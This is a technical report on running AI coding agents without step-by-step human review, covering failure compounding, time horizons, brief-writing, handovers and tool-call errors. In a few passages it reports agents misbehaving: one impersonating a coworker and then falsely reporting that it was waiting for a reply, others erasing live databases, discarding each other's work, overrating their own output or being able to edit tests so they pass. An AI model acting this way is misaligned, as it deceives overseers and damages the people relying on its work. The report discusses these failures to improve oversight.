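# Running Engineering Agents Unattended: Failure Modes, Tool Reliability and Oversight

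## What an unattended engineering run is and what step-by-step review used to catch

A coding agent is a language model that can search and edit a software project's files, run tests and submit the result. By late 2026 some agents work this way for hours or days at a stretch. An unattended run is agent work in which no person reads or approves the intermediate steps. Unattended runs fail in much the same ways as supervised ones, but the consequences are very different, and most of the engineering around unattended runs follows from that difference.

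### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which chooses the next action, and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, carries out the actions, keeps state and decides when to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a shell command, editing a file or contacting an outside service. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, and nothing in the loop itself checks whether that message is true.

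Take a small bug. Customers of a web shop cannot download an invoice if their name contains an apostrophe, and a developer passes that one sentence to an agent. The run might go like this:

1. The model requests a search for the code that exports invoices. The harness runs the search and returns two files, one in a folder called "billing" and one in a folder called "legacy".
2. The model requests the contents of one file. A line in it builds the name of the download from the name of the customer.
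3. The model writes a test with a customer called O'Brien and runs it. The test fails, as the bug report would predict.
4. The model requests an edit that strips the apostrophe.
5. The model runs the test again, and it passes.
6. The model opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes for inclusion in the project, and ends with a message that the bug is gone.

Engineers call the full sequence of decisions, tool calls and results a trajectory. Six steps is short for a trajectory. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 steps on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects, and 33 on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with some trajectories reaching 200. Each step adds text to the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls in a single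 turn could exhaust it. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length, so late in a long run the model may be working from a condensed record of its early steps.

### Fault, error and failure

Suppose in step 2 the agent opened the file in the "legacy" folder, an old copy that the live shop no longer loads. Every later step goes as before. The test calls the old code, fails, and then passes after the edit. The agent reports success in its closing message, but Mr O'Brien still cannot download his invoice.

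*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies three terms from the study of dependable computer systems to agents. A fault is the cause, here picking a file without checking which one the shop uses. An error is the wrong state that follows, in this case a repair in dead code and a context window in which the old file is recorded as the right one. A failure is the broken result, the missing invoice. A fault doesn't always lead to a failure. If the model misspells a command, the harness returns an error message, the model corrects the spelling, and the run continues. An agent can also fix a bug correctly and still fail, for example by leaking a password along the way.

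A run can fail long after the error that caused it. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the failures, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Most of these runs answered research questions rather than writing software, and a language model annotated them, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The pattern does seem to carry over to programming. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

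### Three levels of supervision

Under **approval of every step**, the harness pauses before each action and a person allows or refuses it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses this setting by default. Under **review of the finished pull request**, the agent works through all its steps alone and a person reads only the proposed changes. With **no human review before use**, the changes go into the product after automated tests, a review by a second agent, or no check at all. The term "unattended run" covers the last two arrangements, because in both nobody sees the agent's steps.

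Approval settings don't fully show how closely developers supervise an agent, because many turn approvals off and watch the screen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to monitoring them, which is plausible for interactive sessions where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but less so for long jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, found that they rarely watched an agent live and put their effort into instructions and planning beforehand and into reading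 the code afterwards.

For this report's purposes, a run is also unattended if someone approves the agent's actions without reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without a close look. The survey relied on self-reports from a convenience sample.

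### What the person reading the steps did

Readers helped most by stopping an error before other work depended on it. A developer who knows the shop's code sees the word "legacy" in step 2 and types "wrong file", which takes ten seconds. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers stepped in mainly to correct the course of the work. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65% of respondents), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

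People who reviewed each step also removed clutter as it appeared, usually without thinking of this as oversight. Agents tend to add things nobody requested, such as unneeded helper functions or comments that repeat the line below them. In the same survey, 41% of developers often ran into over-engineered solutions, and 65% had noticed their code growing more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

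People reviewing each step also answered the agent's questions. Scott Wu, chief executive of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says in Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer* that users systematically under-specify their tasks, and that a wrong starting point sends the whole run off course. In the Claude Code records, when the agent stopped on its own, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, asking about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and asking for missing credentials or access in 12%. When people interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to add technical context or a correction.

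With nobody there to answer those questions, the agent has to guess or stop. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done, though anyone who glanced at the screen would have seen the problem.

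### How the ranking of failures changes

When a person reviews each step, they catch almost every error quickly, so the worst faults are the ones that cause the most interruptions. Without a reviewer, the harm from an error depends instead on how long it goes unnoticed and whether anyone can undo it.

| What goes wrong | Someone reads the steps | Nobody reads the steps |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled command returns an error message | A short delay | A short delay, since the model can react to the message |
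| A comment repeats the code beneath it | The reader deletes it | It stays in the file, where later steps and later reviewers have to read past it |
| An edit lands in the wrong copy of a file | The reader stops it at once | Tests and further edits build on it until a reviewer or a customer notices |
| The brief leaves a decision open | A one-line answer | A guess that shapes everything after it, or hours of waiting |
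| A command deletes data that has no backup | The reader can refuse it | The data is gone before anyone looks |

A misspelled command, probably the most frequent fault in the table, does hardly any more harm without step-by-step review. Using the wrong file becomes serious because every call involved appears to succeed. Deletion is a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own memory, and agents have erased live databases this way. Small faults also matter more because an unattended run has more steps in which they can occur and accumulate.

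### Why comments and tool calls came to be named together

A customer quoted on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Opus 4.8*, said the model, released on May 28, 2026, fixed the "comment-verbosity and tool-calling issues" they had seen in the previous version, Opus 4.7. The customer also said Opus 4.8 used tools and followed instructions consistently enough for autonomous engineering work that has to "keep running unattended". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* attributes the statement to Cognition.

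This is a testimonial on the seller's own page. It gives no error rate, count of comments or description of the tasks, so it cannot establish how bad Opus 4.7 was or how much better its successor is. It is still of interest because it shows which problems a company that runs agents for a living chose to mention. Cognition did not explain why it mentioned the two together. The most likely reason is that a developer at the screen can easily fix both, by deleting the comment and repeating the call, but both start to cost real money when the agent runs unattended. A similar association appears on Anthropic's later page for Opus 5.5, where a software developer describes an overnight job across six code repositories that ran unattended for more than 18 hours, and praises the model for comments that were "short and useful". This is also a single user's impression on a seller's page.

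### How common such runs are

The best-known account of overnight work comes from Silas Alberti, Cognition's research head, in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (July 2026). He says that earlier models stayed on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour", and that one finished a database migration but left a series of subtle bugs. He then left an agent running on Claude Fable 5 overnight and woke to find that it had worked for eight hours and made real progress. He does not say how many nights went less well. Many runs now also start without a person. Pesok (2026), in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*, reports that events, schedules and other agents had come to start more Devin sessions than people did interactively.

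Broader figures exist only for the last stage, pull request review, and they disagree. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) looked at 230 agent pull requests merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026, in public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. The sample is small for six agents, whose review rates ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The study also counts only human reviewers other than the author, so if a developer reads every line of an agent's work and submits it under their own name, the pull request still counts as unreviewed unless someone else reviews it.

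*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a much more reassuring trend in public GitHub data. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human work, about 14%, by early 2026. However, 40.1% of agent pull requests had been examined only by the developer who invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human ones. The paper warns that whether agent work looks better or worse checked than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Recorded reviews also include automated ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agent pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those cases only agents had done the reviewing. That leaves about three in ten with a recorded review involving a human, although some people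 will have looked at the code without leaving a record.

The answer therefore depends heavily on who counts as a reviewer, so a single percentage is not very useful. None of these studies also counts runs whose steps nobody read. That number must be higher, because a carefully reviewed pull request can come from a run that no one watched.

The port of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, shows how large an unattended run can be. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The port added more than a million lines and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, did not approve individual steps. He watched the workflows, read samples of the output and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions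 that produced the code instead of repairing the code by hand. At least two other copies of Claude searched each change for bugs, without access to the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and a test suite with over a million checks had to pass before he merged the work. Nineteen known regressions got through, and all have since been fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but there is outside evidence that the new version is in use. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation of Claude Code.

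Both problems in Cognition's statement occurred in the port, and Sumner caught them because he was still reading some of the output. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one working directory began to disrupt each other's work by running version-control commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes. Later, agents started writing suspiciously long comments defending workarounds, and Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

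## Deciding whether a job can run without review, and writing its brief

Sumner could leave dozens of agents translating Bun partly because a suite of more than a million checks would show whether the new version worked. Most jobs start with much less. Anyone who wants to hand over a job for the night should first answer four questions about it:

1. How many dependent steps does it need? A step is dependent if a mistake in it spoils the steps that follow.
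2. Can a machine check the result, or does a person have to look at it and judge?
3. Can someone undo every action the agent is able to take?
4. What would a night of wrong work cost, counting model fees, the time of whoever sorts it out and any harm to customers?

A reliable automatic check can make up for a low success rate. If a job has such a check and each attempt has a 37% chance of success, a passing result takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the failed attempts cost little more than their fees. A job that succeeds 90% of the time but has no check will deliver wrong work that looks finished the other 10% of the time. For many purposes, the less reliable job is therefore safer to run unattended. This doesn't apply to jobs that take irreversible actions, because a check that runs afterwards can't prevent the damage.

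Fees alone can be high. OpenAI researchers' median daily spending on coding agents reached $2,400 in October 2026, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

### The arithmetic of long jobs

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, and a single failed step ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability p^n, which falls quickly as n grows:

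| Success rate per step | 30 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

A benchmark bug fix takes about 30 steps on average, and some trajectories reach 200. An agent that gets 99.5% of its steps right would look almost flawless to someone watching it, but it would fail nearly two-thirds of 200-step jobs.

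*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest job a model can finish at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. If per-step accuracy p is 99.5%, the limit is 138 steps for a 50% chance of success, 44 for 80% and 21 for 90%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles all three numbers, so a small gain in per-step accuracy can make much longer jobs feasible.

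Repairing an error has the same effect as avoiding it, so the chance of success depends heavily on how many of its errors the agent can detect. If the agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.5% to 0.05% of steps, and a 200-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. If it catches and fixes only half, the job succeeds about 61% of the time.

Another option is to give the model fewer steps to get wrong. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) points out that if four tool calls each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed only about 66% of the time. The paper compares ways of turning plain-language questions about code into database-style queries. One model, Qwen 2.5 72B, returned the right result in 58% of trials when it only filled in a structured form that ordinary software turned into a query, but in 25% when it chose tools step by step. The study used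 older open models and only 20 questions, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current agents. Still, if a script can do 150 of the 200 steps, it makes sense to use the script for those steps.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula assumes that a mistake doesn't change the odds of getting the next step right. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no planning or background knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number, even if the total was already wrong.

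Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers in the conversation history with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was itself a problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with the same history, but their accuracy also dropped as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when the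 conversation history contains its own earlier ones.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. That is encouraging, since coding agents now commonly run on thinking models, but it may not carry over fully to software. The thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which could be why the errors did not affect them. A coding agent has to refer back, so one wrong entry in its history, such as the legacy file in the invoice example, can still mislead it. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, and they caution that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

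Averaging across jobs causes a different problem. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of a team's 200-step jobs and 99.1% on the other half. The average is still 99.5%, which the formula converts to a 37% completion rate, but the agent completes 82% of the easier jobs and 16% of the harder ones, or 49% overall. The formula underestimates the overall rate and greatly overestimates the rate for the harder jobs.

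Real agents do show this kind of split. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports results for an agent running on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a failed run therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. With the pattern METR found, the agent can succeed on only about two-thirds of the tasks, however many attempts it gets. The opposite measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task.

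### Time horizons

Counting a job's steps before a run is difficult, so it is often easier to estimate how long the job would take a person. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

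A time horizon measures the length of tasks an agent can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works. Silas Alberti left an agent running for eight hours, but that does not show an eight-hour horizon, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or contractor two hours. Someone who knows the code may need much less.

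METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to mark its upper limit (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its own measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. More capable models have appeared since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

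For unattended work, the 80% figure is more useful than the 50% figure. A developer at the screen can put up with a tool that fails half the time because each failure wastes only a few minutes, whereas a failure in an overnight job wastes the whole night. Even 80% reliability means one bad night in five, which is too many for some jobs, but there is no measured horizon for higher reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. As a rough estimate, the p^n formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon at about one-seventieth of it, if errors arrive at a constant rate.

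The exact values are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that the pace of improvement held up well. It also found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-hour horizon could be anything from under two hours to about nine.

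Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. This suggests that splitting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces should help a great deal, while splitting it into three-minute pieces would bring little further benefit and add more handovers. The pieces need to be separable, and in a long debugging job they often aren't.

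Neither horizon shows how well an agent will do on a company's own work. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. Among the differences, the tasks involve no other agents, limits on resources are loose, and very few tasks punish mistakes.

Results from inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing the software that serves models to users. Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The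 OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed, since an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR hires, but Naam calculates that this doesn't explain all of it.

Horizons also don't measure the consequences of failure. A run that stops with an error message and a run that deletes a customer table both count as one failure. A horizon can help rule out a job that is far too long, but the questions of whether the agent's actions can be undone and how much damage a failed overnight run could do need separate answers.

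### What to put in the brief

A developer who plans to stay at the screen can start with one sentence and correct the agent along the way. For an unattended run, the corrections have to be in the brief. Here is how the developer in the invoice example might have written it:

> Fix invoice downloads for customers whose names contain an apostrophe. The live shop uses the code in "billing". Do not change "legacy", the customer database or any existing test. The job is done when a test customer called O'Brien can download an invoice from a running copy of the shop, the invoice still spells the name correctly, and all existing tests pass. Stop after two hours or $20 in model fees, whichever comes first, and list what is unfinished. If you reach a decision that this brief leaves open, write the question and the options in "questions.md" and continue only with work that does not depend on the answer.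 If there is no such work, stop.

The scope states the outcome and the one fact the agent is most likely to get wrong, but leaves the method open. Anthropic followed a similar rule in a system that built whole applications without human help. It had a planning agent expand a short request into a full specification, but told it to avoid detailed technical instructions because a mistake in them would spread into everything built on them. Without the planning step, the coding agent started building at once from the raw request and produced a less complete application. A scope also needs an upper limit, because agents often change more than anyone asked for.

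The brief should forbid edits to anything that would be hard to repair. It should also forbid edits to the tests, since an agent that can edit a test can make it pass without fixing anything. The brief alone can't prevent an edit, so anything truly dangerous also needs a technical barrier.

The developer should set the acceptance checks before the run starts. In the original run, the agent's own test passed, but a download from the running shop would have failed and exposed the mistake. Letting the agent decide afterwards what counts as finished is risky. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is plainly mediocre. In its system, the coding agent and a separate evaluator agreed on what "done" meant before coding began, and they settled on 27 criteria for one part of a program for making video games.

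A budget limits how much an overnight run can waste and ends runs that are making no progress. It should roughly reflect how long the job is expected to take. If similar fixes take 20 minutes, an agent still working after two hours has probably misunderstood something, and another six hours are unlikely to help.

The instruction about open decisions addresses the most common reason Claude Code stops on its own. The developer can answer a recorded question in a minute the next morning, but a wrong guess can waste the whole night's work. It helps to have the agent read the code and list its questions before the developer leaves, while someone can still answer them.

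### Passing a job from one session to the next

A long job may not fit into one context window. The harness can shorten the history, as Codex does (compaction), or start a new agent with an empty context window and a written handover, which Anthropic calls a context reset.

Anthropic's early scheme for long jobs used two agents and context resets. An initializer agent broke the product specification into a task list. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left written records for the next session. In its simplest form, such a handover needs two files:

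- The task list contains every feature, how to test it and whether it has passed. The agent may change the status of a task but not its wording, so that a hard requirement does not quietly turn into an easier one.
- The progress file records what the last session changed, what it tried without success, which questions are open and what should come next.

A new session reads both files, runs the existing tests to confirm that the project still works, picks one unfinished task, and updates the files before it ends. Because it works on one task at a time, an interrupted session leaves at most one feature half built.

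Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Compaction alone did not fix this, but resets did. A reset also removes old mistakes from the context. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that deleting earlier history reduced self-conditioning in non-thinking models, while telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

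After a reset, the new agent knows only what the handover contains. If the progress file describes "legacy" as the live code, the agent has no earlier search results that might make it doubt this. Entries should therefore include evidence, such as the command that produced a result, so the next agent can rerun it.

Not every job needs this much structure. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped ending its work too early, so Anthropic dropped the resets and relied on compaction. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages. Each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do, and Anthropic recommends removing one part at a time to see whether the result gets worse. A written task list is probably still worth keeping, because a person can read it in the morning.

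### Three jobs

The four questions lead to different arrangements for three common jobs: upgrading an outside library, moving live data to a new database structure, and adding a loosely described feature such as "make the shop better for regular customers".

| | Library upgrade | Database migration | Open-ended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Few, since most edits stand alone | Many, since each change builds on the last | Unknown at the start |
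| Machine check | Build and existing tests | Counts and comparisons, which can miss subtle errors | Only for the parts someone has specified |
| Undo | Restore the old version | Easy on a copy, hard on live data | Discard the changes |
| Cost of a bad night | Mostly fees | Lost or corrupted customer records | Fees and a long review |

The library upgrade is a good candidate for an unattended run, even if it touches 200 files. If one edit fails, the agent can redo it without disturbing the rest. Before starting, the developer should check that the tests exercise the code that uses the library. If they don't, the agent's first task should be to write such tests against the old version, where the correct behaviour is known. An upgrade that changes how the shop stores its data should be treated like the migrations.

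A database migration is best split in two. The agent can write the migration overnight and rehearse it on a copy of the data, as long as it has no password for the live database. In the morning, a person reviews the rehearsal and starts the real migration. Restoring a backup only partly fixes a bad migration once the shop has reopened, because it erases every order placed since. Counting rows would miss many subtle bugs of the kind Alberti described, so the checks also need to compare the results of real queries before and after the migration, which would catch more of them.

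The open-ended feature is the hardest of these jobs to check, though it is also the easiest to undo. Anthropic gave a single agent running Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The result looked about right at first, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The system with a planner and an evaluator cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although the tester got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. An overnight run can still be worthwhile for a request like this if everyone treats the result as a prototype. The developer can try it in the morning, decide what regular customers would want, and write a proper brief for the version that goes into the shop.

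## How tool calls go wrong, what they cost, and how to catch them

Even a well-briefed agent relies on tool calls, and a long run can contain hundreds of them. The model can pick the wrong tool, get the arguments wrong (the inputs a tool needs, such as a file path or search term), or misunderstand the result. The service handling the call can also fail halfway through.

### Seven kinds of wrong call

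The invoice job could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | Example | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does not exist | The model asks for "search_code", but the harness only offers "find_text" | An error message |
| The request is malformed | An edit request leaves out the file path | An error message |
| Right tool, wrong arguments | The model edits the invoice file in "legacy" instead of the one in "billing" | A successful edit |
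| Wrong tool | To add one line, the model uses a tool that replaces the whole file | A successful write |
| Needless call | The model reads a long file that it read ten steps earlier | The same text again |
| Repeated call that acts twice | After a timeout, the model emails Mr O'Brien his invoice again, although the first email went out | A successful send |
| Correct call, misread result | The test command finds no tests and reports no failures, and the model counts this as a pass | A result that looks fine |

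A missing tool or a malformed request causes a visible error, where the agent gets an error message it can react to. The other five usually cause silent errors, where the call appears to succeed and later steps build on its result. Wrong arguments can cause either kind. For example, a path to a file that doesn't exist produces an error message, but a path to the wrong file does not.

An agent can also turn a visible error into a silent one by misreading the error message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It began its command with "sudo", a program that grants administrator rights, and got the reply "sudo: not found", which only meant that the program wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else. It apparently had the rights it needed,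 since the folder it created belonged to the administrator account.

### Visible errors and success

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) examines tool-call errors in Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that draw on 32 applications and 604 tools. A typical task takes about 20 turns, and a script checks the final state of the applications. The researchers ran every model three times on each task. A model's success rate did not correlate significantly with how often its calls raised errors during execution. The researchers suggest that error messages may help a model work out how a tool behaves. Calls to tools that don't exist seemed to matter more, and the leading models made few of them.

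They found the opposite when they compared individual runs. For most models, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without any, and the effect was strongest for GPT-5.

Both results can be true. A model that explores a lot may trigger many error messages and still solve more tasks than one that explores less, so error counts are a poor way to choose a model. Within one model's runs, errors probably cluster on the hard tasks, which fail more often anyway, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap the errors caused. Both results also depend on the harness. The one Li and colleagues started from ended a run by default when a call failed or named a missing tool. They changed it to return the error message to the model, and an unattended run needs the same setting.

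An agent's response to an error message seems to matter more than whether it gets one. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, 610 of them successful. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Observable signs of an error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But agents responded in time to at least one of those signs in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

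### Why silent errors cost more

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested how well agents notice each kind of error by running six models with deliberately faulty tools over 1,920 trials. When a tool returned an error message, agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, they did so in 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detect faults, because agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Asking them to check after every call did not close the gap between error messages and wrong values, and reasoning versions of the models noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions.

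However, an agent can notice a fault without recovering from it. Two fault-free runs agreed with each other only 63.3% of the time, and a missing tool was the only fault that clearly pushed recovery below that level, to 39.9%. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a clear error message doesn't help if the job depends on that tool. Visible errors can therefore be harmful too, but the harness can detect them immediately and stop the run. Because the fault-free runs varied so much, the experiment may also have missed smaller effects of wrong values.

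Silent errors can be very common. In his study of plain-language questions about code, Narasimhan also let four models write the database-style queries freely. In 98% to 100% of trials, the final query ran without an error, but only 30% to 43% of trials returned the right result, so more than half failed silently. The query language was obscure, so current agents should do much better with familiar tools.

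A silent error can also stay hidden for many steps. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first sign of trouble followed about ten steps later. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a website in the wrong folder and found out at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no project there.

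Unverified assumptions about the task or the environment were the most common cause of these decisive errors, at 31%. Misread output caused only 4%, but it may be especially hard to spot. Wang and colleagues found a median of 8.5 steps between a misread or ignored result and the visible failure, compared with five for an invented fact. This is weak evidence, because only ten of their runs began with a misread or ignored result.

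### What one wrong call costs

The smallest loss from a failed call is the retry, which takes a few seconds and some model fees. The error text also stays in the context window, where it takes up space and may cause further mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated Toolathlon runs which found that after a call strayed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray, with model and task held constant. Long results cause trouble even when no call has failed. Between 15% and 35% of Toolathlon runs contained an overlong tool result, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs.

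Repeated attempts can waste far more steps than a single retry. Zhao and colleagues measured what agents did after the point from which a run never recovered. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In another 15%, the agent mainly repeated the same approach, and these runs accounted for 29% of the waste. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took twelve.

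The largest cost of a wrong tool call is usually the later work that depends on its false result. Suppose an agent makes a wrong call when its context window holds 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers bill for). Each step takes 20 seconds and adds 500 tokens, and the harness sends the whole history to the model every time. The provider charges $1 per million input tokens.

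| | Visible error, repaired in two steps | Silent error, found 150 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 40 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Text added to the context window | 1,000 tokens | 75,000 tokens |
| Text the model has to read | 60,500 tokens | 10.1 million tokens |
| Reading fee | 6 cents | $10 |
| Later work to check or redo | None | Up to 150 steps |

The silent error takes 75 times as many steps, but reading the history costs about 167 times as much because it grows with every step. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which would lower both fees. Working out which of the 150 steps relied on the false result is a bigger problem than the $10, and if the harness has shortened the history, the original call may no longer be there to inspect.

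A 150-step delay is long but realistic for an overnight job. The failed runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues had a median length of 27 steps, so a ten-step delay was more than a third of a median-length run. The same share of a 400-step run would be about 150 steps.

### Calls that half succeed

Suppose the agent asks an email service to send Mr O'Brien his corrected invoice and gets a timeout, meaning no answer arrived within the allowed time. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the request got lost or the service sent the email and only the confirmation got lost. In the first case it should send the request again, but in the second, doing so would give Mr O'Brien two copies of the invoice.

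Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish four ways in which the response can differ from what happened:

- **Timeout after dispatch.** The service acts, but its answer never arrives.
- **Delayed visibility.** The change goes through, but a check made immediately afterwards still shows the old data.
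- **Partial success.** The service completes only some of the changes, and may still report success.
- **Stale conflict.** Another program has changed the data since the agent last read it, so the agent's request no longer fits.

The researchers tested a remedy in a simulation with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The baseline agent had instructions to retry failed calls directly. In the second version, a layer of software between the agent and its tools checked whether the action had already happened and retried only if it had not. They ran each version 25 times on each task at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs.

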